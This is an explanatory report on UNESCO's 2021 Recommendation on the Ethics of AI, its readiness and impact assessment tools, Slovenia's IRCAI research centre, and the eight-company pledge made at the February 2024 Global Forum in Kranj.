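# Slovenia, IRCAI and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

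## The Recommendation, its assessment tools and IRCAI

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding international standard that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values, principles and policy advice for governments that develop, buy, use or regulate AI. Slovenia, a member state of about two million people, hosts the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana. The centre works under UNESCO's auspices and led a regional consultation on the draft Recommendation. In February 2024, Slovenia also hosted the second UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, at Brdo near Kranj. Like every other member state, Slovenia is asked to apply the Recommendation at home, where the European Union's AI Act also applies as binding law.

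### Legal status

Under UNESCO's constitution, the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, can adopt two main kinds of standard. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and states do not sign or ratify it. Each member state must still submit the recommendation to its competent national authorities, normally within a year, and report to UNESCO on what it has done in response. No court hears complaints under a recommendation, and a state that reports having done nothing faces no penalty.

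The operative clause of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures suit their constitutions. The text usually uses "should", and "must" appears mainly where the drafters restated duties that states already have under human rights law. So a citizen cannot sue a ministry merely for ignoring the Recommendation, though the same conduct might well break a treaty or the EU AI Act.

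The General Conference adopted the Recommendation when UNESCO had 193 member states. States did not sign it, although UNESCO's own publications sometimes say that all 193 did. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, together with Israel. It rejoined in July 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026, so it is still a member in early December 2026.

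### What the text contains

The Recommendation covers systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, such as learning, prediction or planning. It does not define AI, on the grounds that any definition would need to change with the technology. It applies to the whole life of a system, from research and design through trade and use to disassembly.

The Recommendation has three layers. The first sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The second makes these more concrete through ten principles, including proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The third, which takes up most of the text, gives advice, mainly to governments, on eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender, culture and labour. The Recommendation acknowledges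 that values and principles can conflict in practice, as transparency and privacy can, and leaves the balance to case-by-case assessment within the limits of human rights law.

Under the Recommendation, states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. People may choose to rely on a system because it works well, but they keep the final responsibility, and "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." AI systems should not be given legal personality, and humans should make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Governments should not use AI for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) or for mass surveillance.

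Following the provisions on impact assessment takes more administrative work. Governments should make rules for how public bodies, in particular, predict an AI system's effects on people before harm occurs. The assessment should cover human rights, labour rights, the environment and the position of vulnerable groups. It should allow for outside review and be open to the public "where appropriate". Public authorities should also examine the systems they already run and prohibit any use that would violate their human rights obligations. A government that followed these paragraphs closely would need new rules, trained staff and a budget, so these are worth looking for when a state announces that it is implementing the Recommendation.

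Because countries start from very different positions, UNESCO also undertook to develop one tool for judging how ready a country is and another for judging a particular AI system. It launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and published them in 2023.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a long questionnaire about a country. UNESCO's staff drafted it with more than 20 experts, who split into five sub-groups to go through its five dimensions. The questionnaire in UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) opens with a few general questions. These include whether the government has plans to implement the Recommendation, through a national AI ethics commission or otherwise, and whether it informs people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. The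 rest mixes policy questions with statistics.

| Dimension | An example of what the country has to answer |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Does the national AI strategy allocate a budget to the measures it recommends? |
| Social and cultural | Is there enough online material to train AI systems in every official language? |
| Economic | What share of job vacancies require AI skills? |
| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics does the country produce per head? |
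| Technological and infrastructural | How many kilometres away is the nearest data centre? |

Many of the statistics come from public databases, so UNESCO can fill them in beforehand. The policy questions take more work because most have follow-ups. A country that reports having an AI strategy must then state whether anyone has assessed how well it works, whether it has an implementation plan, and which body leads the work. A strategy document by itself is weak evidence of readiness, but the follow-ups can help show whether the country is prepared to carry it out.

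UNESCO allows each country to adapt the procedure, but the standard version runs as follows:

1. A country asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's field offices and headquarters propose one. UNESCO then seeks high-level political backing, so that ministries will cooperate.
2. A National Stakeholder Team forms. Ideally it includes UNESCO's regional office, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and business.
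3. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support and puts the answers together.
4. After a launch event and training, the team gathers its answers, sometimes with a workshop halfway through to deal with missing data.
5. A wider group comments on the draft country report at a concluding workshop, where UNESCO also presents its second tool.
6. UNESCO publishes the final report on the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory (the UNESCO Observatory), its online collection of country assessments and good practice. The report includes a roadmap of institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen.

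The country can repeat the exercise later to track its progress. There is no pass mark, and UNESCO does not intend the results as a ranking. The assessment is only partly independent, because the ministry responsible for AI normally sits on the team that answers questions about the ministry's own work. However, the consultant is supposed to be independent, UNESCO headquarters assigns a staff member, and an international expert may assist if needed. A published report shows that a government has taken stock, but other evidence is needed to show whether it acted on the roadmap.

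The amount of work left for the government varies a good deal between assessments. According to the OECD's database entry on the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), Cambodia was working on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines but had no finalised national AI strategy. El Salvador did better, with strong legal structures and a leading regional position, according to the summary of findings in Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. UNESCO produced the El Salvador assessment report with the country's own National Artificial Intelligence Agency.

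### The Ethical Impact Assessment

Unlike the RAM, which covers a whole country, the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) covers a single AI system. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies, because procurement is one of the main ways algorithms come into use in sensitive public services. Companies can also use it on their own products.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) starts with scoping questions. The project team describes the system, its purpose and its users, and has to justify using AI at all. It must say whether it considered a simpler method or options without an algorithm, whether the system is meant for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether others could adapt it for either. The team also names who makes the final decision and plans how to consult the people the system will affect, starting with those who have the least power to influence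 it.

The team then goes through the Recommendation's principles one by one. Under each, it first answers questions about safeguards. For safety and security, for example, it must explain how it would know whether someone had corrupted the training data. It then lists the good and bad effects it expects. For each bad effect, it rates the gravity (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), the likelihood and how far the damage could be repaired, and describes who would suffer and for how long. Finally, it states what it will do to reduce the harm and which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately.

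Buyers often cannot answer all these questions, because they did not build the system. UNESCO works through an example in which a public body wants an AI system but owns none of the data and does not yet know what the product will look like. The public body can fill in the project description, the proportionality screening and part of the governance section. It can put the remaining questions to bidders in the tender, where the answers can count towards the choice of supplier, or to the winning supplier afterwards. If it has its own database of images, it can also answer most of the privacy questions and some of the data quality questions.

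The team should begin the EIA at the design stage, when it can still drop the project or choose another method. It should use the EIA again during procurement, to compare suppliers and write obligations into the contract, and return to it at regular intervals once the system is running. A team that fills in the EIA only once, after signing the contract, loses most of these benefits.

UNESCO lets the buyer decide who answers which parts of the EIA, and only encourages public bodies to publish the completed form. It also describes the EIA as a general method that each country has to adapt to its own rules. An announcement that a government "uses the EIA" could therefore mean anything from a binding step in every tender to a single trial. A published, completed assessment is much better evidence than the announcement.

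### How IRCAI became a UNESCO centre

IRCAI is a Category 2 centre, meaning an institute that works under UNESCO's auspices by agreement with a member state but is not part of UNESCO. *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020), the ratification law published in Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, contains the full agreement. IRCAI is legally separate from UNESCO, which accepts no responsibility for what the centre does. In return for serving UNESCO's programme, IRCAI may use the UNESCO logo and put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name. Outsiders can therefore easily mistake it for a UNESCO department, but its statements do not commit UNESCO or its member states.

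The idea for IRCAI came from the Slovenian government. Slovenia hosted a UNESCO-related world congress on open educational resources (teaching materials that anyone may reuse) in September 2017, and its education ministry followed this up in 2018 by proposing an AI centre, according to GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre*. UNESCO asked for more detail that November. According to UNESCO's (2019) paper for the General Conference, it sent a technical mission in January 2019 to judge whether the plan was feasible, and its Executive Board recommended approval in April. The General Conference approved the centre in November 2019 and, at the same session, instructed UNESCO's Director-General to prepare the Recommendation.

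According to the Council of the EU (2019), the plan was to turn an existing unit of the Jožef Stefan Institute, a large public research institute in Ljubljana, into IRCAI. That unit was the Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies, and its head, Mitja Jermol, is now IRCAI's deputy director.

Slovenia's education minister, Jernej Pikalo, and UNESCO's Moez Chakchouk signed the agreement on 5 March 2020. The signed text says this happened in Paris, but The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* says Ljubljana. The National Assembly ratified the agreement on 9 July, by 81 votes to none according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana* (2020). IRCAI (2020) announced that it took effect on 1 October 2020, when UNESCO notified the government that the formalities were complete. The public opening followed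 on 29 and 30 March 2021. More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries registered, and UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, spoke by link from Paris, according to GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI*.

### Mandate, money and renewal

The agreement gives IRCAI eight objectives. It is to do research on AI, develop open solutions for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, train people, spread knowledge about AI, bring different groups into decisions about it, work against gender bias, and promote international cooperation with an emphasis on Africa. It is also to give member states policy support on the technical, legal, social and ethical problems that AI raises. Work on the Recommendation fits most naturally under this last objective. The agreement predates the Recommendation and does not mention it, so IRCAI has no formal role in monitoring or enforcing it.

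The Slovenian government agreed to provide all the resources the centre needs to function, including premises, administrative staff and operating money, which comes through a funding arrangement with the Jožef Stefan Institute. The agreement does not specify an amount. UNESCO may choose to lend experts or staff when its own programme and budget allow. The governing board has at most nine seats. Slovenian bodies hold five (the government, the National Commission for UNESCO, the institute and two university representatives), UNESCO's Director-General has one, and up to three go to other member states. The board approves the annual work plan and examines the centre's reports, including a self-assessment every two years of its contribution to UNESCO's goals.

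In March 2020, Jermol expected IRCAI to operate independently of the institute in about two years, but that plan seems not to have been carried out. Six years later, IRCAI still had the institute's address, and the institute's director, Leon Cizelj, spoke of it as part of the institute's research environment. The agreement did not require a separation, and shared premises alone would not rule one out, but the two are evidently still close.

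The first agreement ran for six years from October 2020. Renewal required an assessment by UNESCO, comments from its Executive Board, and the consent of both parties, with Slovenia or the centre paying for the evaluation. IRCAI marked the outcome at an event on 18 and 19 May 2026. The agenda (IRCAI, 2026) included a talk by Jermol on the centre's "Successful UNESCO Evaluation and Renewal", and in the centre's account of the event (IRCAI, 2026), Cizelj described an eight-year extension of its UNESCO status. Both documents come from the centre and omit the evaluation's findings, so they are good evidence that the status continues but not of how UNESCO judged the work. If the new term directly follows the first, it will last until autumn 2034.

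## IRCAI's part in drafting, explaining and applying the Recommendation

UNESCO started drafting the Recommendation in March 2020. IRCAI's main contribution to the text was an online consultation that July, before it was formally a UNESCO centre.

### From first version to adoption

UNESCO's Director-General chose 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to form the Ad Hoc Expert Group, which wrote the first version of the Recommendation. The group, which included Luka Omladič of the University of Ljubljana, worked online because of the pandemic. *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* (2020), a UNESCO background paper for the group, mentions IRCAI as one of the affiliated centres in UNESCO's AI network.

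| Date | Stage | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2020 | First version of the text | The 24 experts |
| June to August 2020 | Consultation on the first version | More than 800 people or bodies online, and about 1,000 participants in meetings and workshops |
| August to September 2020 | Revised draft, dated 7 September | The 24 experts |
| September to December 2020 | Written comments | 48 member states and two observers |
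| April to June 2021 | Negotiation of the final wording | Delegates from 102 member states |
| November 2021 | Adoption | The General Conference |

IRCAI worked on the second of these stages. The later negotiation between governments is much better documented, in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). Between the two formal sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on more than 300 amendments. Russia proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the operative clause. Several states thought this was already understood but accepted the addition. The delegates also kept the rule that AI systems should not have legal personality, although Japan wanted to leave the question open.

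Slovenia helped to run these meetings through Meta Bole, one of four vice-chairs. The rapporteur named seven states in connection with particular proposals or reservations, but not Slovenia. Slovenia may well have spoken, but no wording in the final text is recorded as Slovenia's.

### The consultation of July 2020

Group II, one of UNESCO's electoral groups, has 23 members, mostly in central and eastern Europe and the Caucasus, including Russia and Ukraine. Experts from these states discussed the first version of the Recommendation online from 27 to 29 July 2020. The programme, IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, lists four organisers: IRCAI, Slovenia's Ministry of Education, Science and Sport, the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO, and UNESCO's headquarters. STA, the Slovenian press agency, described the meeting as IRCAI's first cooperation with UNESCO. STA reported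 that 23 countries besides Slovenia were invited, but its list has only 22, which matches the programme.

The first day was for presentations. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, was to explain the drafting process. Five members of the expert group, including Omladič, were then to present the text and take questions. On the second day the participants split into three working groups, which met at the same time for two hours to examine the draft. The programme gives all three groups the same task and lists three people for each:

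| Group | People listed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Vanessa Nurock (University of Paris 8), Luka Omladič, Magdalena Rakovec (student) |
| 2 | Maria Fasli (University of Essex), Mitja Jermol (Jožef Stefan Institute), Nika Gregorin (Slovenian education ministry) |
| 3 | Gregor Strojin (chair of the Council of Europe's AI committee), Katie Evans (Sorbonne), Maruša Gregorič (Slovenian education ministry) |

Moderators and rapporteurs wrote up the discussions in two closed sessions that afternoon and evening, and the groups reported to everyone the next morning. None of the nine was listed with an institution in the other 22 states. Experts from those states could speak in the groups, but people from Slovenia and western Europe seem to have done most of the summarising.

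IRCAI prepared the report of the consultation and helped combine the feedback from the other regions, according to its *AI and Ethics*. Neil Butcher, of the consultancy Neil Butcher & Associates, gave a talk on the combined results in March 2021. VideoLectures' *Analysis of 6 Regional Consultations on the UNESCO Recommendation* (2021) credits IRCAI with analysing feedback from all of UNESCO's member states, which is a larger claim than the talk's title supports.

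Combining the feedback may have mattered more than the July meeting. UNESCO received more than 50,000 comments on the first version and scheduled five days, from 31 August to 4 September, for the expert group to meet and revise the text (UNESCO, 2020). The experts also had some time in August, but they must have relied heavily on summaries. It is unclear how far they relied on IRCAI's.

### Whether the consultation changed the text

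The experts changed the text a good deal between UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation* (May 2020) and its *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020). They extended the life cycle of an AI system to cover trade and financing, and added a strong emphasis on gender equality and the environment to the aims. They also stated in the opening section that the Recommendation should provide a basis for an Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), which UNESCO later developed.

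No change to the draft can be traced to the Ljubljana consultation. In its cover note to the September draft, UNESCO gave totals for the whole consultation and did not link any revision to a particular meeting. Neither IRCAI nor UNESCO appears to have put the report of the July meeting online, so the two drafts cannot be checked against it. The September preamble's reference to the Council of Europe committee that Strojin chaired did not come from that meeting, because the experts had already included it in May, two months before he took part. The member states moved it out of the preamble in 2021.

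The consultation may still have had some influence. Five of the 24 people who would revise the text were on the programme, and Omladič was also listed for a working group. They could plausibly have used points from the discussion in the redrafting without anyone recording their source, but the same is true of comments they heard elsewhere that summer.

### The brochure

After UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, IRCAI turned to explaining it. In July 2023 the UNESCO national commissions of Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia published a brochure of fewer than 20 pages with IRCAI's support, first in English and German. IRCAI did the layout for the Slovene edition, *UNESCO Priporočilo o etiki umetne inteligence*, and published it with the Slovenian commission in January 2024, just before the Kranj Forum.

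The brochure has two main parts. The first lists ten demands from across the Recommendation, including privacy laws, impact assessments throughout a system's life, ways for people to get redress, public education about AI, and a fair transition for workers whose jobs are at risk. The second covers five of the eleven policy areas in more detail: health, culture, gender, education and research, and the environment. The editors use simple examples, such as translation software that can turn the gender-neutral English "the doctor" into the masculine Slovene "doktor".

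The selection is a fair introduction for a reader with ten minutes, but it is gentler than the Recommendation. It leaves out the rule against social scoring and the rule that AI systems should not make life and death decisions. It mentions surveillance only as an issue that data laws must address. These are among the clearest limits in the original, and a citizen would probably want to know about them.

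The brochure could easily mislead readers into thinking that the Recommendation is binding. The Slovene edition calls it a legal document that "ensures" that every organisation developing AI does so ethically, and most of the ten demands use "must".

IRCAI released the design files on 7 August 2023 under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse and adapt the work for free. In its announcement, IRCAI (2023) encouraged UNESCO commissions in every region to translate the text and make their own editions. The files use a common layout program's format, so a commission can insert its translation without redesigning the pages. In *The UNESCO Recommendation on The Ethics of AI* (2023), IRCAI asks only that users remove the ISBN and the German foreign office's logo.

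The New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO recommends the brochure on its page *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, and the UK National Commission for UNESCO does so in *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. Both serve English-speaking countries and share the existing English version. This shows some demand for the brochure, but the Slovene edition is still the only clear example of a translation made after the release.

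### The study of gender bias

Gender is one of the Recommendation's policy areas. In March 2024, IRCAI released *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, a 20-page study by UNESCO and IRCAI of bias against women and girls in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Daniel van Niekerk was the first author. The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), which contributed to the study, credits IRCAI with leading it.

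The researchers examined OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. They looked at which words the models associated with men's and women's names, whether sentences about different groups were positive or negative, and how varied the generated texts about each group were. One model placed women in domestic roles about four times as often as men. About 70% of Llama 2's completions of sentences about gay people were negative, as were about 60% of GPT-2's.

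These figures are out of date. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was already obsolete when the study came out, and developers have since replaced the other two models several times. Gender bias persisted in later models, though in less obvious forms. In *Nature* in October 2025, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan reported that ChatGPT presented women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote CVs, and that it rated older male applicants more highly. That study also predates the models of late 2026, so it doesn't measure how biased those are.

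IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024) uses the study's findings to argue for putting ethical frameworks into practice. The study is good evidence that the Recommendation addressed a real problem, but it did not test whether the Recommendation had changed the behaviour of any government or company.

### Research workshops at the Global Forums

IRCAI and UNESCO ran a research workshop at UNESCO's third Global Forum, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. They invited abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words on the Recommendation's policy areas and on technical subjects such as data protection. They chose 36 for presentation and named 12 of these the best papers: three first prizes, three second, three third and three honourable mentions. The first prizes went to a study of AI training at a university in Zimbabwe, a comparison of national AI ethics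 policies, and a paper on how Egypt governs AI.

IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* (2025) describes all 12 papers. One honourable mention dealt directly with UNESCO's EIA and proposed using it to build ethical habits among developers as well as to manage risks. João Pita Costa, a senior IRCAI researcher, co-wrote a third-prize paper on Brazil's national AI observatory with six others. Organisers said every submission would be peer reviewed, but the results page does not name the judges or explain how they handled a paper from one of the organisers' own staff.

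In January 2026, about six months later than planned, IRCAI announced that UNESCO had published the 36 abstracts as official proceedings. The attendance figures for the Forum as a whole are less reliable. IRCAI's *12 Best Papers Recognized for Advancing Ethical AI at the Global Forum* (2025) gives over 1,200 participants from 88 countries, while its *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) gives more than 2,700 from 90. IRCAI did not explain the difference.

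The fourth Forum, in Riyadh, was about the Recommendation itself. In IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), the organisers asked for papers on how states had applied it in its first five years, including critical studies of the RAM and the EIA. Davor Orlič, IRCAI's chief operating officer, was one of two people on the editorial board. The workshop was scheduled for 14 September 2026, and Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that the Forum opened the next day. The organisers planned to publish the abstracts by the end of October. If the abstracts include serious criticism, they could be more useful to governments than anything else IRCAI has done on the Recommendation.

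### The UNESCO Chair

A UNESCO Chair is a teaching and research programme that UNESCO recognises at a university or research institution. The Chair on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Education marked its first anniversary in May 2026, at an event that also marked IRCAI's anniversary. IRCAI reported that Wayne Holmes of IRCAI and Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University argued there that AI in education should support learners and teachers and should not replace human thinking or teachers' judgement. This is close to the Recommendation's advice on education. The account of the event does not list courses or publications from the Chair's first year.

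### The Recommendation's share of IRCAI's programme

Most of IRCAI's work is about using AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as better health and climate action. This is within its mandate, which covers much more than ethics. IRCAI listed about 100 items on its news page from 2021 to late 2026. Only four deal directly with the Recommendation or the Global Forums: the brochure, the 2025 awards, the proceedings and the 2026 call for papers. Including the gender bias study and the Chair would bring the total to six. About 26 items present the Top 100, IRCAI's list of AI projects that serve the development goals. These counts are a rough measure of IRCAI's focus and a poor guide to its budget or staff time.

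Eight items concern programmes with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The main programme, the Compute for Climate Fellowship, began in 2023 and pays for start-ups to test ideas for tackling climate change. IRCAI and AWS announced eight start-ups in November 2024 and 23 in July 2025. The fourth edition, in 2026, offers up to $2 million in AWS credits, which recipients spend on Amazon's services. The two organisations also ran a competition on climate, gender and health with Zindi, a platform for data science contests.

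IRCAI planned an ethics working group to oversee all its projects, partnerships and funding bids, partly to avoid "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to improve an organisation's image. A partnership with a large AI company is an obvious case for the group to review. The centre's description of the group names one person, the philosopher Vanessa Nurock, and includes no reviews of any partnership.

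## The Kranj Forum of February 2024 and what came of it

Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation organised the Kranj Forum at the Brdo Congress Centre on 5 and 6 February 2024, under UNESCO's patronage. More than 600 people from almost 70 countries took part, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The forum's two main outcomes were a pledge by eight technology companies and organisations to follow the Recommendation, and the UNESCO Observatory, which UNESCO presented on the first day.

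### The two days

On the first morning, officials from 15 countries, including Chile, Senegal, Vietnam, Estonia and the United States, briefly described the state of AI and its governance at home. Jamaica's representative said that three members of its AI working body were under 30. Romania had an AI adviser in the prime minister's office whom companies could also consult. Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported in *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* that about 50 countries, including Slovenia, were taking part in the RAM and that another 150 would join soon. The second figure cannot be right, because the total would exceed UNESCO's 194 member states.

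The afternoon included the opening speeches, a ministerial session on regional approaches, and a discussion of whether countries could harmonise their AI rules worldwide. The discussion was timely because EU member states had approved the text of the AI Act three days earlier.

The second morning dealt mostly with data and inequality. The afternoon had five panels, which Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge*, summarised:

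- **Business:** Telefónica, Microsoft, Mastercard, LG and others described their experience and restated their commitment to ethical standards.
- **Courts:** Courts around the world were already using AI while governments were still writing the rules. The panel wanted judges to learn how to apply existing human rights law to it.
- **Gender:** Emilija Stojmenova Duh, the minister for digital transformation, said that AI built mainly on data about men discriminates against much of the population.
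- **Online platforms:** Speakers discussed how UNESCO's guidelines for platforms bear on AI, particularly in elections and in violence against women.
- **Civil society:** Panellists described countries where civil society groups contribute evidence and policy proposals to the readiness assessment.

It is unclear what IRCAI did at the Forum. The ministry's accounts of the two days name dozens of speakers and moderators but do not mention IRCAI, and nothing on IRCAI's news page is about the Forum. Its staff may well have attended or helped behind the scenes, but the ministry ran the event, and there is no good reason to credit IRCAI with the results.

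### Where the speakers differed

Stojmenova Duh argued that standards should be global because people everywhere want dignity, freedom and respect for their rights. She also said that data belongs to people rather than to governments or companies, and that AI models and algorithms belong to everyone. That last view differs from the practice of Microsoft and Salesforce, which had just signed UNESCO's pledge and sell access to their models and algorithms.

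Other speakers wanted binding rules. In *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Pejčinović Burić (2024), the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, promoted the AI treaty that the Council was then negotiating. She stressed that it would be legally binding and open to countries outside Europe. It opened for signature in September 2024, a few months later than she had expected. Her colleague Matjaž Gruden thought governments could also reuse existing rules, such as those that limit monopolies.

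Igor Papič, Slovenia's minister for higher education and science, doubted that AI systems were intelligent at all. In GOV.SI's *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle*, he suggested calling them "virtual intelligence" and talking about the ethics of the people who use them. His doubt has become hard to defend, given what AI systems have done since. His point about users' responsibility doesn't depend on that doubt, and the Recommendation also holds people responsible for what AI systems do. However, focusing on users leaves out developers, who make many of the decisions that determine whether a system is safe.

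Fadi Daou of Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva, objected to the emphasis on regulation and risk management. According to Globethics' *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (2024), he wanted governance to focus mainly on setting a strategy and raising money for AI that narrows the gaps within and between societies. He also thought education got too little attention.

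Several speakers shared his concern about resources. Renata Vicentini Mielli of Brazil's science ministry called for investment in data centres so that countries could keep control of their health and security data. Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, wanted states to fund universities that cannot compete with private companies. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that AI was almost absent from work on hunger, poverty and water because such work brought little profit.

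Daou's complaint fairly describes where the attention goes, but it is a weak argument against regulation. A country that imports all its AI still needs rules for it, although even good rules will not give its universities computing power.

### What the eight signatories promised

The signatories were GSMA, INNIT, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce and Telefónica. Their letter is two pages long. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics* gives the fullest account of it and quotes several passages.

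The signatories began with the benefits of AI and a list of its risks, including discrimination, disinformation, fraud, cyber-attacks and harm to copyright and democracy. They then accepted that businesses share the duty to respect human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI. They also accepted responsibility for making sure their products are safe and comply with UNESCO's essential principles.

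The more practical passages cover three things:

1. **Due diligence.** Someone must look for the adverse effects of AI and take timely measures to prevent, reduce or remedy them, "in line with domestic legislation". The signatories called this "an ethical minimum which must be upheld".
2. **Testing before release.** The signatories described this as essential but insufficient, because developers keep updating and retraining systems that are already on the market.
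3. **Assessment after release.** For this reason the signatories said they were "conscious of the need to establish and maintain" risk assessments and mitigation once a system is in use.

The reasoning about updates is sound, and it has become more important as developers release new versions more often. But being conscious of a need is much weaker than promising to meet it. Media Rights Agenda identified only one specific commitment, to collaborate with UNESCO on building ethical and responsible AI. Its account mentions no deadline, outside audit, duty to publish results or risk level at which a company would hold back a product.

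### Whether the letter "compels" anyone

UNESCO said in its press release, *AI Ethics*, that the agreement "compels the companies to fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights". UN News' *World News in Brief* went further and reported that it compels them to guarantee those rights fully.

The letter has little or no legal force. UNESCO cannot make law for companies, and the Recommendation they promised to follow is voluntary even for states. Le Priol (2024), reporting from the Forum for *La Croix International*, described the initiative as non-binding. The reference to domestic legislation weakens the letter further. Companies are legally compelled to carry out due diligence only where national law already requires it, and elsewhere the letter gives regulators and injured people no new means of enforcement.

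A public promise can gain legal force indirectly. Under EU consumer law, a trader that advertises its adherence to a code of conduct may be misleading customers if it breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in that code. Most of what the eight promised is probably too general to meet that test.

UNESCO also said that companies had never before engaged with the United Nations in this area, which is hard to reconcile with the Business Council for Ethics of AI that it mentioned in the same press release. Microsoft and Telefónica already co-chaired that UNESCO council. The pledge may still have been the first joint commitment of its kind.

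At the Forum, Oliver Marsh of the NGO AlgorithmWatch told Le Priol that voluntary initiatives can collapse when they conflict with financial interests. His example was the social network X, which left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation in 2023. He thought UNESCO's effort might prove more solid but said it was too early to know. Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation said civil society would have to hold the signatories to account. That is difficult without regular reports to compare with the promises.

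### Who signed, and when

Most of the leading AI developers did not sign, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Baidu. Of the signatories, Microsoft and LG AI Research came closest to being leading developers of general-purpose models, and in 2024 Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's models. GSMA is a trade association for mobile network operators, so its signature does not commit its members. Media Rights Agenda describes INNIT as a Silicon Valley food technology company.

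This matters most for testing before release, because the companies that build the most capable models decide how to test them. The signatories are more relevant to how businesses use AI. Mastercard and Telefónica serve huge numbers of customers, and a badly chosen system could do those customers real harm, whoever built it.

Sources differ on when the companies signed. STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024) gives Tuesday 6 February, while Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) gives Monday 5 February, the opening day. Monday seems more likely, because Le Priol places Audrey Azoulay's remarks about the commitment on that day and the ministry wrote that the companies "reaffirmed" their commitment on Tuesday afternoon.

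### The pledge since 2024

Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, called on every technology company to follow the first eight. No other company appears to have signed the letter since. The eight do not seem to have reported jointly on what they did about it, and UNESCO does not seem to have published an assessment of their progress.

Salesforce joined the Business Council under an agreement concluded at the Forum. UNESCO announced that Salesforce would carry out impact assessments and promote the Recommendation to other businesses, but did not say how many assessments, by when, or whether they would be published. UNESCO and GSMA signed a separate partnership in Mexico City, according to GSMA's *Unlocking the power of ethical AI in sustainable development*. In 2026 Uruguay set up a national business council for AI ethics, led by its chamber of information technologies, according to Digital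 Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council*.

The Business Council's tasks include helping to design and apply the EIA and contributing to regional regulation. This role is awkward because companies know things about their products that UNESCO needs to learn, but they also have an interest in assessments that are easy to pass.

### Evidence on what companies do

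*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, provides the best evidence on corporate practice. It is the first report of the AI Company Data Initiative, which the two organisations based on the Recommendation. Antonio Zappulla, the foundation's chief executive, moderated one of the country panels at Kranj.

The researchers covered 2,972 companies, mostly large ones. A language model read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire wherever it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the results, and companies could correct or add to their answers.

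| Practice | Share of companies that report it |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| A data protection impact assessment | 18% |
| Ability to trace ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
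| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

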